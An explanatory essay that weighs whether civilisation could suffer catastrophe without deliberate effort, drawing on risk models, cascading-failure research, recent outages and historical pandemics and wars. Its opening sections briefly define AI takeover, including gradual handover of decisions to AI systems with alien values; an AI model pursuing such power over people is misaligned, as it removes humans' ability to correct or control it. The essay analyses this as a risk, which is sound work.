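# Is the world robust enough that only active effort could cause a catastrophe, short of an AI takeover?

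## What does it mean to say that only active effort could cause a catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe would end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual list of possible causes includes asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Among people who work on AI, much of the worry is about AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world and humans cannot take back control. Some people who take this danger seriously worry much less about the others because they believe civilisation is robust. Robustness is the ability to keep working through a shock, while resilience is the ability to recover after a shock has done damage. If civilisation is robust enough, accidents and bad luck will not destroy it, and a catastrophe would require someone to actively work towards one.

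### Where the claim comes from

In 2023, a commenter wrote that the world is "really robust" and that it would take "active effort to really derail it". The commenter was replying to Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), who had published rough probabilities for various bad futures. AI takeover made up a little under half of Christiano's total. The rest covered mass death from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism, along with failures that need not kill anyone: a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and a society that drives itself mad. The commenter offered rival estimates, with a large allowance for outcomes that fitted no category. Apart from that allowance, the commenter saw the main difference as greater scepticism about existential risk without takeover.

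This claim is an intuition from a comment thread, offered without an argument. The commenter found no single misuse scenario especially convincing, but expected AI systems to be very good at generating weapons and put the chance of existential disaster from all the misuse scenarios together at one in ten. So the active effort could come from people with weapons, but the commenter doubted that a catastrophe would happen without such effort.

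Christiano answered that the world is "reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures", because no outer feedback loop corrects the latter. He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that people notice when they are dying and fight back, whereas they may not notice their institutions sliding into a permanent dystopia, or may notice only after they have lost the means to reverse it.

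The exchange ended there, in agreement, which is a little odd because the two claims differ greatly in strength. The commenter had started with doubts about existential risk without takeover, and existential risk includes permanent ruin as well as extinction. Christiano claimed only that the world is robust against extinction. The phrase "active effort" fits either claim.

### How bad an outcome

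The meaning of the claim depends on which kind of catastrophe is supposed to require active effort. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within about five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Collapse is the loss of industry, large-scale trade and effective government across most of the world. Extinction is the death of every human. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved.

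Thresholds for catastrophe vary widely between writers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. That death toll is roughly a hundred times lower than a tenth of humanity. By this definition, the claim that only active effort could cause a catastrophe is false, because pandemics have killed that many people without anyone intending harm.

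The claim becomes easier to defend as the death toll rises. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), explain why most damaging processes never come near to extinction. People tend to avoid and discourage activities that hurt them, so a harmful process must either need little human help or get around that avoidance (prevention). Once the harm is obvious, people cooperate to contain it, so the process must obstruct them or have too much momentum to stop (response). Even after a worldwide disaster, survivors remain in scattered and isolated places, some with several years of stored food, so the process must reach all of them or stop them from ever rebuilding (resilience, in a sense close to the one above). In terms of probability:

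P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global, given that it starts) × P(it reaches everyone, given that it is global)

No factor can exceed one, so each further stage can only lower the result. If response and resilience each stop nine in ten of the processes that reach them, the chance of extinction is a hundredth of the chance of the original catastrophe. The nine in ten is only illustrative, and it somewhat overstates how well the defences work, because a process violent enough to defeat one layer has often damaged the next one too. A war that destroys governments, for example, also destroys the bodies that would have organised relief. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a related point about "risk factors" such as bad global governance, which would kill nobody directly but would weaken the defences against other dangers.

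A clarification from Christiano shows how much the last factor matters. He explained that by "most humans die" he meant more than half, and he admitted that he had been imprecise in treating this as nearly the same as extinction for causes other than takeover. If half of humanity died, about four billion people would still be alive, and what happens to them matters to the claim that the world is robust.

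Existential catastrophe is not simply the top rung of this ladder, however. It includes extinction, so it is at least as likely as extinction, and some versions of it skip the lower rungs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual preprint that estimates no probabilities, distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, meaning the lasting loss of human influence over where civilisation goes. It points out that disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster, and insists that each step from a first failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. By that rule, getting from "AI could cause severe disruption" to "AI could kill everyone" takes a good deal of further argument. The rule applies equally to reassuring claims, since good evidence that some people would survive anything is not yet evidence that humanity's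 prospects would survive too.

An AI takeover is defined by its result, however it comes about. If people handed over one decision after another until AI systems with alien values ran the world and nobody could take control back, that would be a takeover, even if no system had ever sought power. The qualification "short of an AI takeover" therefore excludes one of the main ways things could go permanently wrong through drift. It leaves collapse without recovery, lasting tyranny by humans, and the commitments and collective madness on Christiano's list.

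### Effort at what?

The claim is informative only if "active effort" refers to what people are trying to bring about, rather than to how hard they work. People have put enormous labour into digging up and burning fossil fuels without meaning to change the climate, and if that counts as active effort, the claim excludes hardly anything that humans do. Even when the claim is about people's aims, it can be read in three ways.

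An intended catastrophe is one that a person, group or AI system was trying to cause. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of terrorists who release an engineered virus that eventually kills everyone. A by-product catastrophe results from hostile acts with a narrower aim. For example, two nuclear powers fight over a border, and the smoke from their burning cities ruins harvests on other continents. An undirected catastrophe results from nature, accident or cascading failure without a hostile act, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory despite the precautions.

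Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks more finely, by how many people it takes to set them off and what those people know and want. Their seven classes fall into the three readings like this:

| Class of risk | How it begins | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | An asteroid, or an unusually deadly natural pandemic | Undirected |
| Unseen | A few people try something new and do not foresee the harm | Undirected |
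| Accident | A few people foresee the harm, do not want it, and cause it anyway | Undirected |
| Latent | Many people cause indirect or delayed harm without knowing it | Undirected |
| Commons | Many people know of the harm and fail to coordinate to stop it | Undirected |
| Malicious | A few people want widespread damage | Intended |
| Conflict | Many people do deliberate harm, mostly as a means to something else | By-product |

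The match is rough. Genocide, for example, belongs to the conflict class, and its purpose is killing, but its target is a people and not the world. Still, five of the seven classes are undirected, and they share little except the absence of an enemy. Anyone who claims that undirected catastrophe is very unlikely needs a reason that covers all five. A general tendency to avoid harmful activities is a decent reason in the case of accidents. It is a weaker one for latent risks, where people do not yet know there is anything to avoid; asbestos was widely used before anyone realised what it did to health. It hardly applies to commons risks, where people know about the damage and carry on. The case for robustness then has to rest on the later layers, response and resilience.

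### The trouble with war

The meaning of "active effort" matters most for war. A great war consumes whole economies, and everyone involved knows that it does harm, so it is clearly active effort in the ordinary sense. But the belligerents want territory, security, or simply not to lose, and a leader could order a nuclear strike without wanting civilisation to end. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that in most conflicts the parties intend harm "only as an instrumental goal". They add that wars resemble commons problems, because the sides fail to reach a settlement that all of them would prefer.

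If war counts as active effort, a nuclear war that brought down civilisation would not contradict the commenter's remark. But the remark would then offer very little comfort, because states have waged war throughout recorded history. If only an attempt to derail the world counts, the remark is much more reassuring but also much easier to refute, since a single plausible route from an ordinary war to permanent ruin would be enough.

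The commenter did not say which reading they meant. The context favours the one more open to objection, though not decisively. Christiano had listed more destructive war among his causes of mass death without takeover, and anyone who thinks his figures for such causes are too high presumably has to think that war is unlikely to cause death on that scale.

War is also likely to weaken the defence layers that work against accidents. Prevention works because people avoid activities that hurt them, but wartime governments organise such activities and reward the people who are good at them. Response depends on cooperation, but the parties to a war destroy each other's capacity to cope. If robustness depends on people broadly cooperating once a disaster becomes visible, then how well societies handle earthquakes or epidemics may be weak evidence of how well they would handle a war between great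 powers.

### Effort already spent

Some of the active effort needed to cause a catastrophe has already been made. States spent decades designing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and a short series of actions could now launch those on alert. Where this kind of standing capacity exists, the further effort needed may be tiny, however large the total.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a nuclear war that starts from a system fault or human error as an accident, along with the escape of an engineered pathogen from an experiment. The harm grows differently in the two cases. A false alarm that sets off a launch fits well with what they call leverage, where damage multiplies enormously in a few steps. Their engineered virus is a cascading risk, which spreads through many moderate steps, and people have a chance to intervene at each one. A laboratory's stock of a dangerous pathogen is also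 standing capacity for harm, even if the people who made it had no hostile purpose.

Defenders of the claim that the world is robust can fairly reply that people who build dangerous things usually surround them with safeguards, because an unplanned launch or leak would hurt the owners too. A small error therefore has to get past locks, procedures and sceptical staff before it releases anything. Whether those safeguards hold is an empirical question. But the argument now relies on people working continuously to prevent a catastrophe, and on their continuing to do so, rather than on a catastrophe requiring great effort to cause.

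Standing capacity also makes it harder to distinguish undirected catastrophes from by-product ones. If a faulty circuit launched a missile, no hostile act would be involved. If a head of government launched it because a false warning looked real, the launch would be a hostile act prompted by an accident, with the narrow aim of retaliation. It should make little difference which of these happened, and a version of the claim that ruled out one but allowed the other would be hard to apply to the cases that matter most.

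### A weak form and a strong form

The claim is best split into a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that nature, accidents and cascading failures are very unlikely to kill everyone. The strong form is that, short of an AI takeover, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects is very unlikely to happen by accident or as a by-product of war. The commenter's original remark amounts to the strong form if it covers war. In his reply, Christiano supports something like the weak form but rejects the strong one.

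Both claims depend on what "very unlikely" means. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment by Pamlin and Armstrong that gives probabilities from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios that could eventually lead to irreversible collapse. The top of that range is more than a hundred thousand times the bottom, and an optimist could call either end unlikely. In the dispute between Christiano and the commenter, the useful standard is whether the other routes are improbable enough to neglect compared with takeover.

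The weak form has good initial support, though more for natural hazards than for accidents with human technology. The review *Extinction of the human species* reports that the literature suggests extinction from exogenous threats, those from outside human activity, is extremely unlikely, and that the data on them are comparatively good. It reports far greater uncertainty about threats of human origin, and describes it as unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation are as causes of extinction. For accidents with human technology, the weak form therefore relies more on the fact that nobody has shown how the last survivors would die. That is some evidence, but less so for technologies that do not exist yet.

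A mechanism would count against the weak form if it could operate without an enemy and still reach people who are isolated and well-stocked, or leave survivors unable to sustain themselves. *No Place to Hide?* examined which regions could best withstand nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, large eruptions, large-scale cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics, and found no place on Earth that is resilient against all of them. This means that every refuge is vulnerable to at least one hazard, but it doesn't show that any single hazard would defeat every refuge. Extinction would require such a hazard, or several disasters close enough together that no refuge could withstand them all. The study's result for Australia is perhaps more troubling for optimists, because Australia is resilient across the widest range of scenarios, yet even there continued trade and international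 cooperation are essential.

The strong form has more ways to fail. It would be less plausible if we found evidence that a collapsed world would stay collapsed, that wars tend to escalate well past the aims of those who start them, or that ordinary failures can spread through trade, power and food systems faster than anyone can contain them. A believable account of a society locking itself into a terrible order without a single violent death would also count against it. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not by itself refute either form if the survivors recovered. Anyone who survived a decisive counterexample would be poorly placed to study it, so we have to test the claim indirectly, by looking at how smaller systems fail, how far past disasters spread, and the occasions when a larger disaster almost happened.

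## What makes a civilisation absorb shocks, and what makes it fail?

Most shocks do limited damage because they miss most people, because important things have spares or substitutes, and because people keep stores and repair what breaks. Each of these protects against some kinds of damage but not others. If only active effort could cause a catastrophe, no accident or run of bad luck should be able to defeat all these protections at once.

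### Sources of robustness

Humanity's geographic spread protects it against damage that stays where it starts. An earthquake can ruin a city but leave most people in the world unharmed. This spread gives much less protection against a disease that travels with people or a change in the whole atmosphere. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, note that air travel can turn a local epidemic into a pandemic, and that annual passenger numbers rose from two billion to four billion between 2000 and 2019. The things people depend on can also be less spread out than the people themselves. For example, some critical infrastructure is clustered near volcanic areas, so even a fairly small eruption could cause disruption far away.

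Redundancy means having a spare, such as a hospital's emergency generator. It works well if the spare and the original fail for different reasons. If both have the same defect, such as a fault in a program copied from one to the other, a single cause can break them both, which is called a common-cause failure. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) contrasts ecosystems, in which several different species can fill the same role, with engineered systems, whose backups are usually close copies of the original.

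Substitution means doing the same job in another way, such as running buses when a city's trains stop. It copes with surprises better than redundancy does, because nobody has to predict which item will run out. But it fails when the alternatives have disappeared, or when they depend on the same source without anyone realising. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down. The carmakers had been trying to reduce this sort of risk and had still missed it. The same problem would be far more serious in food, where the world increasingly relies on a few staple grains from a few countries.

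Stockpiles give a society time to restore supply. Three months' worth of food would cover a total loss of supply for three months, or a 25% shortfall for a year. That is enough for a closed port or a bad harvest, but not for a disruption that lasts several years. Some things, such as electricity, are also hard to store. A grid holds little in reserve, so it can fail within seconds of losing supply. Stockpiles also cost money every year but are needed only occasionally, so competing firms have a reason to keep them small.

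People who notice damage and respond to it are the most flexible protection, because they can deal with problems that nobody planned for. But they need to see the problem early enough and be in a fit state to act, and even then they can make things worse. When world food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own consumers, and Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that this usually pushes prices up further. Automation may also give people less chance to intervene. Manheim cites an argument by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, that competition forces humans to give up control of technical systems.

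### Systems that need all their parts

Manheim uses farming to illustrate fragility. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and losing any of them would eventually have stopped the work. But it depended on few things, neighbours could lend what was missing, and trouble on one farm rarely coincided with trouble on the next. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet access and software on distant servers. Manheim imagines a dairy farm that loses its inventory software and then cannot feed its cows. This example seems a little overstated, since the farmer could presumably check supplies in person, but irrigation that only a computer can operate is a more serious case.

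Suppose a system stops if any one of its parts fails, and the parts fail independently. If part i fails in a given period with probability F_i, then:

P(system fails) = 1 − ∏(1 − F_i)

Each term 1 − F_i is the chance that one part keeps working, and ∏ means we multiply these chances for all the parts. With 20 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, the system's chance of failing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 such parts it is about 63%.

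If each of the 20 parts has an independent backup, a part and its backup both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the system's risk falls to 0.2%. But if a tenth of failures have a cause that disables the part and its backup together, the chance of losing both is 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.009² from separate ones, or about 0.00108, and the system's risk rises to about 2%. A second backup of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it too.

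The formula describes a single system, whereas civilisation has many. If ten regions each relied on a separate 20-part system with an 18% risk of failure, the chance of all ten failing in the same period would be about one in 25 million. If all ten also relied on one shared part with a 1% risk, that chance would be at least one in a hundred. So the risk of all the regions failing together depends much more on what they share than on how often things break in any one of them. An AI model that most companies used could become such a shared part.

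### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock large enough to bring it down is almost certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis instead concerns some invention that by default ruins the civilisation that makes it. In Manheim's version, every invention could be useful and harmless on its own. The danger would come from inventions accumulating, so policing malicious people would not reduce it. If he is right, a catastrophe could happen without anyone working towards it.

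The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says it fails if any of them is false in the way he describes. The first is that new technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. This would be false if new technologies favoured robustness in all such systems. Distributed computing, which spreads work over many machines and keeps running when some fail, arguably improves both efficiency and robustness.

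He also assumes that economic growth keeps absorbing people's effort without producing a large surplus. If resources were abundant, people could easily maintain spare capacity, and the hypothesis would fail unless fiercer competition used up the surplus.

Finally, Manheim assumes that weaknesses are hard to find before they cause a failure, an assumption he considers particularly critical. If engineers could find weaknesses easily, they could protect against each one without maintaining general spare capacity. He mentions formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, as a possible step in that direction.

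Manheim argues that fragile, complex systems lead to collapse only if they have no simpler replacement and their failures spread or share a cause. Failures must also be rare enough for people to build far more than they could maintain or replace before anything goes wrong. Small failures can therefore be protective, because they expose weaknesses early. Moderate spending on safety may prevent small failures but not a large one. Firms have little incentive to spend more, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, however much damage its failure does to everyone else.

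Manheim gives a good reason to expect too little spending on robustness, but a much weaker case that this makes collapse nearly certain. An industrial society that loses the best way of doing something usually falls back on a worse way, and it collapses only if the worse way can't keep it going. Manheim is right that old equipment gets scrapped and old skills die out, but people can relearn some skills and improvise some equipment. He also thought the risk was probably not yet critical. The hypothesis has no timescale, so no number of years without a collapse would disprove it.

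### How failures spread

Parts can fail separately or for a shared reason, but one failure can also cause the next. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, using two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station. Either also stops working if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

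The cascade starts when some power stations fail at random and their computers fail with them. These losses cut other stations off from the main grid, so those stop too, along with their computers. The computer network then breaks up, which disables more power stations. Damage passes back and forth between the two networks until nothing more fails.

A single random network has a large connected cluster if its nodes average more than one link each, whereas two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.45. If the average is four, random failures must remove 75% of a single network's nodes to eliminate this cluster, which shrinks gradually as nodes fail. In the two interdependent networks, the limit is about 39%. Just below this limit, about 31% of each network still works, and just above it almost nothing does. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the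 same contrast between gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt failure in interdependent ones.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the highly connected nodes that help a single network withstand random failures, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node does.

The model is much harsher than reality, because no node has a battery or a second supplier and nobody repairs anything. Its thresholds therefore can't be used to estimate how much damage a real grid could take, but it does show how mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. A shock that is only just fatal causes the longest cascade, which takes a very large number of steps. This is mildly reassuring, because people could intervene if each step lasted hours.

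Tight coupling takes that time away. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are tightly coupled and complex enough for their parts to interact in ways the designers did not foresee. Several small faults, each harmless alone, combine before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help much, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

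Perrow's argument gives us reason to expect accidents, but not necessarily enormous ones. A chemical plant can be tightly coupled inside but only loosely linked to the plant in the next country. Arnscheidt and colleagues come closer to asking whether the world as a whole is becoming more like a single plant. They borrow a thought experiment in which someone ties together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade has a similar effect. A country whose harvest fails can buy food abroad, which makes small shocks less dangerous, but the same links can carry a large failure from one country to another.

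Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish between the hazard that starts a disaster, the vulnerability of whatever it hits, and amplification, the process that makes the total damage much larger than the direct impact. They give the example of the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. They also describe latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For instance, if people cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, it would warm very quickly if they stopped. A collapse that began for an unrelated reason could end the spraying and bring a climate shock as well.

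The article's main conclusion is that global connections, declining diversity and dependence on advanced technology have made large catastrophes more likely, even though all three bring benefits. This is plausible, but the article offers a conceptual framework without any probabilities, and an expensive shipping delay is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. However, if connections make small shocks easier to absorb and large ones harder, then a good record with small shocks, which is a common argument for robustness, could accompany a growing risk of large ones.

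### Two failures nobody intended

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. A new type of rule for detecting attacks had 21 input fields, but the code that ran it supplied only 20 inputs. At first this did no harm, because the early rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a specific value in that field. The software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The tests had missed the error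 because they also accepted anything in the last field, and the program that checked new rules was built on the false assumption that all 21 inputs would be present. Releasing the rule in stages would have exposed the fault on a few machines first, but CrowdStrike had not done this.

According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors (the security program on each machine) were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered was probably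 lower.

The Iberian blackout developed far more quickly. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, with no single root cause.

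The immediate problem was high voltage. Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage goes too high, and some of Spain's generators had been helping to hold it down. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage and set off others. Plants producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected four seconds later.

Several safeguards did not work as intended. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand. They had disconnected some of them earlier, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, with no time to connect the rest. Operators had also calmed earlier oscillations in the grid, but the measures they took raised the voltage. An automatic system cut off some customers, as it would in a power shortage, but this could not stop a failure caused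 by high voltage. The event looks very much like one of Perrow's normal accidents.

Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 that night, a little under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at 04:00, a little under 16 hours after it. Some early attempts at a black start, in which engineers restart power stations without outside electricity, had failed. The rest of Europe had no noticeable disruption apart from a brief interruption in a small part of southern France.

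### What does a quick recovery prove?

Both cases show that a large system can fail without anyone attacking it. They are also good evidence of resilience to failures of this kind. Most of the hardware was undamaged, the engineers were healthy, and the surrounding world still had food, fuel and working communications. Batteries, emergency generators and food stored at home can cover much of a 16-hour outage. But even a hundred quick recoveries from blackouts like the Iberian one would be weak evidence about recovery from a failure that destroyed equipment on several continents or killed many of the people who know how to repair it.

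The limits on the damage are perhaps more informative than the speed of the repairs. The CrowdStrike fault could not spread to computers that lacked the file, and the Iberian failure did not take down the rest of the European grid. Neither limit depended on quick human decisions. Undirected failures often meet boundaries like these because not everything uses the same software or power lines. A global catastrophe would need a failure that crossed nearly all such boundaries, which neither of these came close to doing.

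These failures also count somewhat against Manheim's route to collapse, which requires failures to be so rare that people build far beyond what they can maintain. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, and ENTSO-E (2026) recommends better voltage control and closer monitoring. But such fixes mostly guard against a repeat of the last failure. ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind, and the next serious blackout may well be of a new kind too.

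### Does survival need a special mechanism?

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an online essay from 2026, argues that a civilisation dies out by default. A complex system has far more ways to be broken than to work, so it keeps working only if some specific and powerful mechanism holds it within narrow bounds. A human body has such mechanisms for its temperature and blood chemistry, but the essay's author doubts that civilisation has one. The essay also argues that competition makes matters worse, because anyone who spends money on preventing distant disasters falls behind rivals who don't.

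If this argument is right, the world needs active effort to avoid catastrophe, which is the opposite of the claim that only active effort could cause one. The author admits that the argument in its full form could easily be wrong.

One commenter replied that mosquitoes are complex too, so by the same reasoning they should be very easy to wipe out. This is a good objection, because a system's chance of survival depends on whether it recovers from shocks and depends little on how many ways it could be broken. Surviving mosquitoes breed and replace the dead. The commenter pointed out that humans also reproduce and rebuild, and that they can adapt deliberately, as they did when governments agreed to phase out the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer.

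Various mechanisms keep people alive, though there may be no single one that keeps civilisation as a whole going. Many need constant effort, but that effort often brings an immediate reward. The same commenter pointed out that humanity would starve if everyone stopped eating, yet nobody worries about this because hunger makes people eat. Grid engineers are in a similar position, because faults in their work show up quickly and the public complains.

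The essayist answered that this feedback doesn't exist for every threat, and that a few exceptions would be enough for a catastrophe. For competition to reward preparation, the essay argues, disasters must be frequent enough to punish the unprepared and mild enough to leave survivors. Ordinary epidemics and power cuts meet both conditions, but a disaster that has never happened and might happen only once does not. The phase-out of CFCs shows that people can sometimes act before the worst happens, though the commenter conceded that the solution was fairly cheap.

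The essay also relies on the way small risks accumulate. With a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 90%, and 10,000 years about 37%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk started at 1% and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. The 1% figure is also only an illustration, so the calculation doesn't show how large the risk is now.

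The comparison with mosquitoes works better for the human species than for industrial civilisation. Humans lived in small groups with simple tools for most of their history, and a scattered population could in principle grow again, as mosquitoes do. A chip factory can't reproduce, and it depends on thousands of suppliers that in turn depend on power, transport and chips. People's ability to adapt and rebuild is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt that humans would go extinct, but a weaker reason to doubt that civilisation would collapse, because much of that rebuilding relies on systems that a collapse would take away.

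## Were the worst disasters in history anyone's intention?

The computer crash of 2024 and the Iberian blackout were tiny next to the worst disasters in history, some of which killed several per cent of everyone alive. The deadliest was probably an epidemic, and many of the others were epidemics or famines. If only active effort could cause a global catastrophe, we would expect the deadliest events to be the work of people who meant harm.

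### The deadliest events on record

Nobody counted the dead in most of these disasters, so the tolls are estimates that vary by source. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used Wikipedia's lists for *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), and his draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives a toll for each of the largest events. Muehlhauser calls his figures in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution* personal guesses, and those for wars and atrocities follow the writer Matthew White. Fabiano (2023) used the specialist literature on the three worst epidemics for *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe*. The table below also uses estimates from Ord (2020), in *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*, and from 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*.

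| Disaster | Estimated deaths | Share of world population | Reading | Estimates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 20–122 million | 5–27% | Undirected | Ord, 80,000 Hours, Steinhardt |
| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas after 1492 | 15–45 million | 3–10%, over a century or more | Undirected and by-product | Muehlhauser, Ord |
| Conquests of Genghis Khan, 1206–1227 | 37.5 million | 9.5% | By-product | Muehlhauser |
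| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.5–100 million | 0.9–6% | Undirected | Fabiano, Ord |
| Second World War | 66–70 million | 2.9–3.1% | By-product, including intended genocide | Muehlhauser, Steinhardt |
| Great Famine in Europe, 1315–1317 | 8 million | 1.7–1.9% | Undirected | Steinhardt, Fabiano |
| Famines in east-central China, 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% | Undirected | Steinhardt |
| First World War | 15–20 million | 0.8–1.1% | By-product | Muehlhauser, Steinhardt |
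| Great Chinese Famine, 1959–1961 | 29 million | 1.0% | Undirected, largely from government policy | Steinhardt |
| COVID-19, to April 2022 | 6–20 million | 0.08–0.26% | Undirected | Fabiano |

The tolls for COVID-19 and the higher toll for the Americas are calculated from shares of world population. The figure for the Great Chinese Famine comes from Steinhardt's working notes and is less reliable than the rest. COVID-19 counts as undirected whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident.

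None of these disasters was an attempt to destroy humanity. Even the Nazis aimed to destroy particular peoples, not everyone. So we have no historical success rate for such attempts, but these disasters show how much damage can happen without one.

### Disputed tolls and mixed causes

The dispute over the Black Death matters most, because the estimates of its death toll fall on both sides of a tenth of humanity. Steinhardt puts it at 27%, while Fabiano thinks about 10% is reasonable and that the highest figure on Wikipedia, 44%, is nearly impossible. Fabiano starts with Europe, where the loss of a third of the population would be 5.5% of the world's people. A similar death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%. Asia held over half of humanity, but there are almost no records of the plague there. If China was the only part of Asia hit, at half the European rate, that adds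 another 3%. The figure for China is a guess, and without it the total is 7%.

Estimates of Europe's death toll also vary, from about 39% of Western Europe's population to more than 60% of the whole continent's, according to Asimov Press. The historian Ole Benedictow defends the high end in *The Black Death*, with 50 million dead. If he is right, Europe's deaths alone amounted to about a tenth of the world's population.

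However, historians have mostly worked from places with good records, which were often towns. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, instead used 1,634 pollen samples from 261 lakes and wetlands to compare farming in 21 regions in the century before the plague and the century after it. Medieval farming needed a lot of labour, so if half the farmers in a region died, its cereal pollen should have fallen. It fell sharply in some regions but held steady or even rose in others. Pollen measures farming rather than deaths, but it's hard to see how farming could have expanded in a region that had just lost half its people. This makes the highest estimates of Europe's death toll less likely.

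The highest estimate of deaths from the 1918 influenza is almost six times the lowest. Fabiano prefers a 2018 study's estimate of 17.5 million, and argues that if more than 25 million had died, censuses around the world would have to have missed the drop in population. The often repeated figure of 100 million comes from an earlier paper that counted about 50 million deaths but suggested, without justification, a range going up to 100 million. Ord still uses a death toll of 3% to 6% of humanity, which is closer to the older estimates.

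Scholars disagree about both the death toll in the Americas and its cause. Ord says we can't rule out that more than 90% of the population died within a century, but nobody knows how many people lived there at the start. He also finds it very difficult to distinguish deaths caused by disease from those caused by war and occupation. Steinhardt attributes most of the deaths to disease. The invaders mostly did not spread smallpox on purpose, but people they had driven off their land or forced to work were presumably less able to survive it.

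War and disease were linked in other disasters too. According to Ord, a besieging Mongol army brought the Black Death to the Crimean town of Caffa, and fleeing merchants carried it to Italy. Gavi's *History's Seven Deadliest Plagues* reports that troop ships brought the 1918 influenza to Bombay, and as many as 18.5 million people then died in South Asia. Hunger may also have made the Black Death worse. *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* reports that people whose skeletons showed signs of earlier physical stress apparently faced a higher risk of dying in it, though a study of a later plague in Italy found that less frail people died more often.

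So a hostile act can make an undirected disaster considerably worse, but the disaster may not need one. Merchants were already trading across the Black Sea, so the plague would probably have reached Italy without the siege.

Famines are the hardest to classify. A drought may start one, but government policy often determines how many people die, and White lists Mao's rule as an atrocity with 40 million deaths. A government with a disastrous farm policy is usually trying to produce more food, so its mistakes, like burning fossil fuels, are not an active effort to cause a catastrophe.

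### Does the Black Death refute the claim?

If the Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity, it is probably the only event on record that roughly qualifies as a global catastrophe. The conquests of Genghis Khan were spread over two decades, and the losses in the Americas over a century or more. No one set out to cause the plague, so a global catastrophe can happen without active effort.

That refutation depends on a single event whose toll could have been 5% or 15%. The refutation is much stronger with a lower threshold. Steinhardt's draft lists 17 events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, and 12 of them were famines or epidemics. Only two of the 11 events since 1500 were wars, World War I and World War II.

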